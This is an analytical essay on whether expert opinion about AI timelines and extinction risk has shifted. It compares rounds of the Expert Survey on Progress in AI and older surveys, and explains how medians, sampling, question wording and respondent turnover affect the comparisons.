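# Has expert opinion on AI risk shifted, and how should older surveys be weighed against newer ones?

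## What expert surveys on AI ask, and what counts as a shift

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect researchers' forecasts of when machines will match human abilities and how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey, a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 and 2024 rounds drew 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

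The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% in the 2023 round and 10% in the 2024 round. Both numbers come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report that appeared soon after AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026. AI researchers may have become more worried in the little more than a year between rounds, but the two numbers are not enough to establish that. AI Impacts drew a new sample for each round, so the median could have doubled without any researcher changing their mind.

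### Dates and dangers

ESPAI covers two quantities that people often confuse. One is a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI Impacts' main measure is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chooses to use them. The researchers combine the individual forecasts into one probability curve and report the year it reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that year as 2047 for the 2023 survey. The same curve reached 10% in 2027, so 2047 is the middle of a very wide spread.

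The other quantity is the probability of a very bad outcome, which AI Impacts asks about in several ways. The general version specifies no deadline or mechanism. Other respondents, chosen at random, get a version about humans losing control of advanced AI, or one limited to the next 100 years. Everyone also divides 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming HLMI will exist at some point. Press coverage tends to omit part of the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls the January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question also covered outcomes in which people survive with no power over their future.

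Between 2022 and 2023, expert forecasts for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier, but estimates of the risk did not rise, even though an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve safety problems. Grace and her co-authors found that the HLMI forecast came forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, while the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%. On the question that assumes HLMI will exist, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

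Evidence that experts' timelines have shortened does not show, without further argument, that their views on risk have changed. Somebody who used to expect HLMI in 2060 and now expects it in 2047 need not change their answer to a risk question that has no deadline. A researcher can also come to think both that powerful machines are nearer and that people will manage them better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. That is fairly strong support for a shift in timelines, but not for a shift in views on risk.

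The same review also shows why the fieldwork date, when respondents answered, matters. The review, written in early 2026, gave 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey. Researchers had already supplied the answers behind a newer figure, 2042, in December 2024, but AI Impacts had not yet published them.

### Medians, means and samples

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size. On the general extinction question in 2023, it was 5%. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, was higher for the same respondents, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Neither figure shows how widely researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for December 2024, when a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

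From 2023 to 2024 the median answer to the general question doubled, but the mean rose only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. This is probably partly because people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose that of 100 people, 52 answer 5% and 48 answer 10%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.4%. If three people switch from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, but the mean rises only to 7.55%. Real answers are much more spread out, but the 2024 result was also close to the point where a few changed answers can move the median a lot. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, with the three versions of the question pooled. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version.

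Whether a survey returns to the same people also affects what it can show about a shift in opinion. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample each time, as ESPAI does with researchers who have recently published papers. A panel questions the same people again. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted researchers who had answered ESPAI in 2016, by its own account the first time anyone had done this for AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announces a current three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. A panel can show directly that a person has changed their mind, whereas a change between cross-sections may partly reflect people entering and leaving the population surveyed.

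### Three meanings of "opinion has shifted"

People who report a shift in expert opinion usually mean that individual researchers changed their minds after seeing new systems or hearing new arguments. This is the most interesting of the three claims and the hardest to establish from separate samples.

A shift can also mean that the field's membership changed. If veterans put the risk at 5%, newcomers put it at 15%, and nobody changes their mind, the average still rises from 7% to 10% when newcomers grow from a fifth of the field to half. Turnover on this scale is plausible in AI. Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area for only five years, so many had probably not yet started in it when AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016.

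Another possibility is that people now say what they already thought. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many prominent researchers signed in 2023, came with the explanation that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and its organisers meant it to remove that obstacle. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in 2026, complained that executives choose measured words for the press but "express fear privately" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). This is weak evidence about surveys, because Coxon was describing company leaders, and a questionnaire exposes a researcher far less than an interview does. Greater candour should therefore have changed survey answers less than it changed public statements. If it did change them, the older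 surveys understated concern at the time, and part of the apparent rise comes from people reporting concern they already had.

### Six sources of a difference

Several other things can separate two survey results, and they have nothing to do with anybody's opinion. It helps to write the whole sum out:

*observed difference = change in beliefs + change in membership + change in who replies + change in wording + change in how answers are combined + sampling error*

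Membership means who belongs to the population a survey sets out to describe, which is not always the whole field. ESPAI covers published authors, so when a leading AI company publishes less, its staff drop out of the survey population even though they are still building AI. AI Impacts thinks such researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round for this reason.

Most people invited to take part don't respond (about 85% in 2023 and 90% in 2024). This causes non-response bias if their views differ from those of the people who do. The bias can distort a comparison between years if it changes from one survey to the next, but does little harm if it stays constant. For example, if worried researchers were over-represented to the same degree in both rounds, both results would be too high, but the difference between them would be roughly right.

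Wording can affect forecasts more than any other difference between surveys. AI Impacts also asks when "full automation of labour" will arrive, meaning the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. This sounds close to HLMI, yet in 2024 the forecast for it was 2098, 56 years later than the one for HLMI. Wording has little effect when the same question is compared across ESPAI surveys, since AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word, but it can have a very large effect when ESPAI is compared with another survey.

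The method of combining answers usually makes a less noticeable difference. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI forecast as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, although no respondent had changed an answer. In a reanalysis published by AI Impacts (2024), Tom Adamczewski examines how much further such choices can move a forecast.

Sampling error is the variation due to chance in who is sampled. For a mean, it is usually measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general extinction question, with a mean of 15.7% and a standard deviation of 22.1 points, so the standard error was about 1.8 points. For the 1,321 people who answered in 2023, it was about 0.6. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(1.8² + 0.6²),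 or about 1.9 points, so chance could easily explain the rise from 15.7% to 16.2%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 16.2% to 18.3% in 2024. If about half of that year's 1,489 answers were to the general version, as in 2023, and were similarly spread out, the increase is about two standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty.

The sum is only a rough way to account for a shift, because the parts can interact (newcomers may react differently to a given wording) and with medians they do not add up exactly. It also has no separate term for greater candour. A questionnaire records only what people write down, so an analyst will normally count franker answers as a change in beliefs.

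*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The study attributes the gap to a self-selected audience, the difference between the two populations, an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", the use of bands instead of free numerical answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Only the last of these is a reason for beliefs to have changed. The study cannot measure how much it contributed, and rightly does not conclude that concern grew tenfold in two years.

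The rise from 5% to 10% in ESPAI is a much cleaner comparison. AI Impacts sampled authors from the same six venues both times and used nearly the same wording, and both figures are medians, which leave little room for choices of method to affect the result. This largely rules out wording and method as explanations. The rise could still reflect changes in beliefs, in who publishes at those venues, or in who is willing to reply, or it could be chance, and two cross-sectional surveys alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

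### What experts think and what is true

People use expert surveys for two purposes. Müller and Bostrom wanted to clarify how opinion was distributed among experts. A government deciding how to prepare mostly wants to know what AI will do, and treats expert opinion as evidence about that.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace defends using the survey both as a record of what researchers think and as a guide to what will happen. Commentators had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys showed that this was false. The first use only requires that researchers hold the views they report. For the second, Grace argues that every policy on AI rests on some guess about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. This use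 also requires the researchers to be at least roughly right, which they may not be even if the survey records their opinions accurately. Grace and her co-authors acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though their forecasts were closer than those of superforecasters.

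When survey answers shift because people with different views have joined the field, the new results still show what the field thinks today. A reader who wants to know what will happen also has to ask whether the newer answers rest on better evidence, and turnover alone is no reason to think they do.

### Who counts as an expert

To qualify as an expert for ESPAI, a person needs a recent paper at one of six venues. This rule is transparent and keeps the organisers from picking people whose views they like, but it also admits many authors who have never thought hard about catastrophe. Other surveys define expertise differently. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, gathered 272 experts, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more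 than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's threshold for a catastrophe included a million deaths or 100 billion US dollars in losses, which is so far below extinction that the result is not comparable with ESPAI's.

AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) separates surveys of AI experts from surveys of people who specialise in AI safety or governance. It also notes that the organisers of one forecasting tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman to take part as an AI expert, although he was not one.

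The dispute matters because views on risk vary with background. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowing the arguments may raise concern, in which case safety specialists deserve extra weight. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety and work in the field, so a sample of specialists would show high concern even if the arguments were weak. A correlation at one point in time is consistent with both explanations.

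## The survey repeated in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024

A series of surveys can be informative even if people disagree about who counts as an expert, as long as the organisers select respondents by the same rule each time. ESPAI's rule changed most in 2023, when AI Impacts went from recruiting at two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion probably explains little of the trend.

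The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labour (FAOL). Each wait is the forecast year minus the year respondents answered. The 2024 forecasts come from Portfolio, the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues, and the respondent counts from AI Impacts.

| When respondents answered | Respondents | 50% date, HLMI | Wait, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL | Wait, FAOL |
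|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, which is the figure AI Impacts first published and later corrected to 2060. The date moved two years between 2016 and 2022 and twelve in the following round if we use the original figure, or one year and then thirteen if we use the corrected one. Either way, most of the shift came after 2022.

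Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, but the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The widely reported 48-year drop in the FAOL forecast between 2022 and 2023 therefore includes 28 years that reversed the earlier rise. By the end of 2024, the FAOL date had moved 66 years earlier since 2022, but only 38 years earlier since 2016. The choice of starting year hardly matters for HLMI, which moved 18 years earlier since 2022 and 19 since 2016.

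AI Impacts also asks when four particular occupations will be automated, and these forecasts show the same pattern. In 2023, researchers expected all four to be automated sooner than they had in 2022. But for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers, the 2023 forecast was still later than the one from 2016. Only the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier over the whole period. Most of the short-term task forecasts from 2016 had also moved later. So researchers have not expected everything sooner with each survey, although their HLMI dates did move earlier each time.

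The FAOL dates deserve less trust than the HLMI dates. Half of the respondents normally give probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a 50% date 142 years away depends heavily on how the fitted curves continue beyond the 50 years those respondents considered. The dates also depend on how the answers are summarised. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, while the combined forecast was 120 years. Counting 100 years from 2016 gives 2116, the same date as the combined forecast of 2023, so comparing the first round's median with the third round's combined forecast would hide the change between them.

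### From dates to waiting times

A forecast date can stay where it is while the event gets closer. For any two rounds:

*change in the wait = change in the forecast date − time between the rounds*

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38. Researchers kept roughly to their earlier date, whereas a constant 45-year wait would have moved it to 2067. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* fits this pattern, with a 50% date of 2060, then 41 years away. It is only a rough check, because that survey's definition included machines able to do "almost every" human task as well as those able to do every task.

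Between 2016 and 2024, the predicted wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the first and last surveys. The other 19 are revisions to the predicted date: one year between 2016 and 2022, thirteen between 2022 and 2023, and five between 2023 and 2024. Portfolio reports the fall from 45 years to 18, which is correct and more useful for estimating how long society has to prepare. But it overstates how much researchers changed their forecasts, which the 19-year revision measures better.

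Even this depends on how a forecaster should have expected the date to move. A researcher who thinks of HLMI as a long building project that is on schedule should keep the same date as years pass without surprises. Another researcher may think that HLMI needs a breakthrough that is equally likely in any year. For this researcher, a 50% chance within 45 years corresponds to a chance of about 1.5% a year. If 2016 to 2022 brought neither the breakthrough nor any news about it, the researcher should still say 45 years in 2022, which would move the date to 2067. Keeping the date at 2060 would mean that the yearly chance had risen to about 1.8%.

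The flat period before 2022 can therefore mean that researchers saw what they had expected, or that they had come to expect modestly faster progress. The dates alone don't show which, and many respondents probably didn't think in either way. The later movement is much less ambiguous, because both kinds of researcher would have had to revise a great deal. On the breakthrough view, a wait of 18 years corresponds to a chance of about 3.8% a year. On the building-project view, the schedule would have to be 19 years shorter than the original.

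A one-year difference between these waits is not meaningful. Subtracting 2022 from 2060 gives 38 years, but Grace and colleagues report 37 for that round, presumably because they used unrounded figures. Respondents to the 2024 round answered in December, so 17 years describes the wait until their forecast date of 2042 about as well as 18. As of December 2026, that date is 16 years away.

Between 2022 and 2023, the year in which the forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date moved thirteen years earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 round had earlier 50% dates but later 10% dates than the 2016 round. So the change was mostly in the middle of the forecast curve. This could happen if people who used to give very late dates abandoned them, while those who already thought HLMI might come within a decade changed their forecasts little. That would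 still be a real shift in opinion, but it wouldn't mean that the whole field now expects HLMI thirteen years sooner.

Grace and colleagues also calculated a timeline indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then assumed the pace would stay the same. For example, if an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20. In the 2023 round the median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The projections concern single areas of AI and ignore any acceleration, so they do not confirm the HLMI date, but they do suggest that it fits researchers' beliefs about their own work better than the FAOL date does.

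### Fourteen months around ChatGPT

Of the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved, 13 came between the second and third rounds. Respondents to the second round had finished by early August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the third round, in October 2023, researchers had also seen GPT-4, chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two public letters about the dangers of AI had drawn many signatures, and governments had begun to discuss regulation. AI Impacts called the period between the two rounds "an eventful fourteen months". The fourth round came about fourteen months after the third, and the HLMI date moved by another five years. That was much slower than the change around ChatGPT's release, but far faster than the change of one year between 2016 and 2022.

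The jump is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, comparing averages after excluding the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would appear in about one in ten thousand surveys for the HLMI forecasts and one in two hundred for the FAOL forecasts. A change in the balance between the two question formats could not have produced the jump either. Half of the respondents name years and the other half give probabilities. In 2023 the first group's forecasts put HLMI 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, but even 34 years is less than the previous round's combined forecast of 37.

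It is harder to explain why the forecasts changed. ChatGPT and its successors may have changed researchers' minds, but the evidence for this is mostly timing, and several things happened at the same time. AI had also progressed rapidly between 2016 and 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020. Yet researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 gave almost the same date as those surveyed in 2016, which this explanation also has to account for.

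Part of the jump in 2023 may have been a delayed reaction to progress that specialists had already seen. Many researchers who publish at AI conferences don't work on language models, and may have paid little attention to GPT-3. ChatGPT let them all try a general-purpose system on their own problems, and GPT-4, released a few months later, was considerably more capable. The public debate could also have contributed, by making early dates sound less eccentric.

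Another question in ESPAI gives this account some support. AI Impacts asks respondents whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share rose only four points between 2022 and 2023, while the expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third. If researchers had moved their forecasts earlier mainly because their own areas had sped up, the share should have risen more. It seems more likely that they were reacting to something outside their own work, probably general-purpose language models. The evidence is not strong, because the question records only whether progress sped up, not by how much. Researchers whose area was already accelerating would give the same answer even if it then sped up much more.

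Beliefs about what would follow HLMI hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. AI Impacts also described an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does nearly all research speeds up its own improvement, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even" every time. The only median that changed was the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions thirty years after HLMI, which rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' timelines for powerful AI much more than their expectations of its effects.

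### The risk answers, question by question

The 2016 questionnaire had no question specifically about extinction, only the one about five possible long-run effects of HLMI, the worst of them "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, explains that AI Impacts added two direct questions in 2022 to check whether people who chose the worst category really had something on the scale of extinction in mind. A third, limited to the next 100 years, followed in 2023. Only the five-outcome question therefore reaches back to the first round. These are the answers from the two rounds on either side of ChatGPT:

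| Question | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes one | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause one within 100 years | new in 2023 | new in 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

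The answers to the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years barely changed. One mean rose by half a percentage point and the other fell by about one. The spread of answers to the general question also stayed the same, with the middle half covering 19 percentage points in both rounds.

Answers to the direct questions rose in 2024. The median on the general version doubled to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2% across all three versions, from 1,489 answers. The equivalent for 2023 is 16.6%, the average of the three means in the table weighted by the number of people who answered each version (1,321, 661 and 655). If AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in about the same way in both years, the increase across all three was about 1.6 points, slightly less than the 2.1 points on the general version alone.

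The share of respondents who gave at least 10% also rose modestly in 2024, when it was 51% for the three versions together. In 2023, the shares for the separate versions ran from 41% to 51%. Two versions had medians of 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered them can have given 10% or more, and the 51% must belong to the third version, about losing control of AI. Given the numbers of respondents above, the pooled share for 2023 must have been between 44% and 48%. The increase was therefore between 3 and 7 percentage points, and it does not depend on the general version of the question alone.

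On the five-outcome question, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But Grace found that the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, and singled this out as the most notable change between the two rounds. Those groups are small, about 50 people in 2022 and at most a dozen in 2016, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The rise also came before ChatGPT, when the forecast date for HLMI was barely moving.

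In 2023 the trend reversed. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Only about one respondent in ten gave it at least 25%, so the share at 50% or above was no larger than that and probably well below the 9% of 2022. The fall in the mean is also unlikely to be chance. The samples were 559 and 2,704 people, and if their answers were about as widely spread as those to the general extinction question, the drop is nearly five standard errors. Quoting only the rise from 3% to 9% by 2022 as evidence of growing alarm leaves out the 2023 result.

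The average probability of an extremely good outcome fell too, so respondents moved some of their probability from both ends towards the middle, which doesn't show that they had become much more hopeful. The people who answered the five-outcome question in 2023 also answered one of the direct questions, where their average was between 14% and 19% depending on the version. It is odd for people to give 9% to extremely bad outcomes and considerably more to human extinction and the other outcomes in the direct questions, which mostly fall within that category. In 2022 the gap between the general extinction question and the five-outcome question had been less than two points.

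Either respondents used the five categories differently in 2023, or their concern fell and the direct questions did not capture it. The first explanation seems more likely, because answers to both direct questions that can be compared stayed flat. The reversal is good evidence against a steady rise in concern since 2016, but fairly weak evidence for a decline. Portfolio's report on the 2024 round does not cover the five-outcome question, so it cannot show whether the mean recovered when the answers about extinction went up.

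ESPAI also asks how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The share of respondents who thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern was 86% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion, the share fell from 79% to 77%. For three other scenarios, in which dangerous groups build powerful weapons, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows, the shares were between 71% and 73% in 2023 and between 69% and 72% in 2024. Each change is small enough to ignore on its own, but none of the shares clearly rose in 2024, when the extinction answers did, so a general increase in worry about AI does not explain the rise in those answers.

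### Safety research and the pace of progress

Most respondents want society to prioritize AI safety research more. AI Impacts defines this as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. The share who said it should have more or much more priority was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Support had grown since 2016, but Grace and colleagues found only a slight increase between 2022 and 2023. Most of the growth therefore happened before ChatGPT, in years when the forecast date for HLMI barely changed.

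Respondents rated the priority of safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", which makes the trend hard to interpret. If society spends more on safety research every year, a researcher who gives the same answer in 2016 and 2024 wants more total spending in 2024. A stable share of respondents who want higher priority could therefore mean that support has grown, or only that spending has not caught up with what researchers thought necessary all along.

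Views on the pace of AI are much more divided. AI Impacts asks which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. In 2023, 38% chose a faster rate, 27% the current one and 35% a slower one. Portfolio gives the 2024 answers as 34%, 29% and 34%. "Faster" had lost its lead, though support for "slower" had not grown.

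The split among people who preferred a slower rate changed more. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so the share who chose "somewhat slower" must have fallen, from 30% to about 25%. This is consistent with the small rise in the extinction answers, and the same people may account for both. The 2024 shares add up to only 97%, which is more than rounding can explain, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight, though the rise from 5% to 9% is somewhat more reliable.

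The "current speed" also changes over time. A researcher who was content with the pace in 2023 but thought progress had since sped up might choose "somewhat slower" in 2024 without having changed their mind about the best pace. Respondents also had to assume that all projects would slow down equally, which removes the worry that a careful company or country would fall behind. They might answer differently about slowing down in the real world, where that isn't guaranteed.

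*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. That is at least 16 points above ESPAI's 34% two years earlier, but the two surveys measured different things. The newer one concerned frontier development in particular and counted support for stopping it, whereas ESPAI's question covers AI progress as a whole and offers "much slower" as its most restrictive answer. Opinion may well have moved towards restraint since December 2024. The clearest test would be to put ESPAI's own question to a new sample of authors from the same venues.

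## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the forecast date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL). That 56-year gap is about three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved from 2016 to 2024. AI Impacts assigns respondents to questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and most of the gap must come from the questions.

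### Tasks and occupations

Researchers expect full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the definitions look similar. The main difference is that HLMI concerns every task and FAOL every occupation. Both questions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for FAOL should be no later than the one for HLMI.

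Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap in 2023, and Portfolio reports that the team was still unsure after the 2024 round. They suggested some possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or an economic collapse might give later dates for FAOL. But the typical respondent would have to expect decades of disruption to produce a gap this wide. Another is that people who get the FAOL question have just forecast the automation of particular occupations, and thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

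The remaining suggestions come from trial interviews, in which AI Impacts asked people to think aloud as they answered. Some respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may answer the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instructions. These misreadings seem the most likely causes, since capable robots and public acceptance could each plausibly take decades longer than capable software. ESPAI can't confirm this, because the two sets of questions differ in several ways at once.

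The gap has also changed over time, from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, so analysts can't convert one measure into the other by subtracting a constant. Some of this change is noise in the very distant FAOL dates, and some could come from people reading the same words differently. Since ChatGPT, "every task" may make people think of computer work more than it did in 2016. If so, part of the movement in the HLMI date comes from people interpreting the question differently, without any change in their beliefs about machines. This is speculation, but repeating a question word for word does not rule it out.

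News reports usually quote only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes its own HLMI forecast as biased because it leaves out the much later answers about full automation of labour (FAOL).

### Different standards for "human-level"

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues compared ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL dates but wrongly defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom, who coined the label for their own questionnaire. ESPAI uses the label for something much harder to achieve, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The wrong definition makes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates look natural, since machines should obviously master most professions before all of them.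 Under ESPAI's definitions, "every task" and "every occupation" ought to arrive at about the same time.

Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. One expert reported being unable to say what a "typical human" was, and needed persuading to answer at all.

Their paper also describes two earlier surveys. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference about three achievements, one of them the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at another conference in 2011 about "human-level machine intelligence". The table lists their results beside the later ones.

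| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Pass a school exam for nine-year-olds | 2030 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Do Nobel Prize-level research | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Reach human-level intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
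| ESPAI, 2016 | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2061 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers (FAOL) | 2136 |

The table isolates the effect of the definition only in its first three rows, where one small group gave dates 15 years apart. The other rows come from surveys of different kinds of people. The 21-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's date and the HLMI date from the 2016 ESPAI is not good evidence that researchers became more sceptical, because the ESPAI respondents were forecasting something considerably harder.

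The same problem affects comparisons with the newest polls. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of those researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition doesn't cover physical work or cost, and it doesn't require the system to do every task, so a researcher could believe that AGI in this sense has arrived and still expect HLMI in 2042. AI progressed a great deal between December 2024 and October 2026, and forecasts may well have changed too, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

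Public statements can be even harder to interpret. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the answer makes a large difference. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 50 years ahead) put it 34 years away. A consistent forecaster would give the same probability curve either way. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

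A researcher might have only a vague sense of when HLMI will come. If asked for the year when the chance reaches 50%, she might say 20 years from now. If asked instead for the chance within 20 years, she might say 30%, because predicting a definite event by a definite date seems bold, and for 50 years she might say 60%. A straight line between those two answers crosses 50% at 40 years, twice as far away as her answer to the first question. The list of years may also influence her, since she could take the inclusion of 50 as a sign that the organisers find such a long wait reasonable.

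ESPAI uses both formats in every round, so the effect should largely cancel out between rounds, but it doesn't cancel out in comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their 2040 is best compared with the forecast from the 2023 ESPAI respondents who also named years. That forecast was 17 years, which also gives 2040. Those respondents gave the same date for a much harder achievement, so if anything they expected faster progress, whereas a comparison with ESPAI's 2047 from the same round could suggest that experts had grown more cautious. The comparison between the two 2040 dates is still rough, because one is a median from four small groups and the other comes from a curve that AI Impacts fitted to a much larger sample.

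### "More than 25 years"

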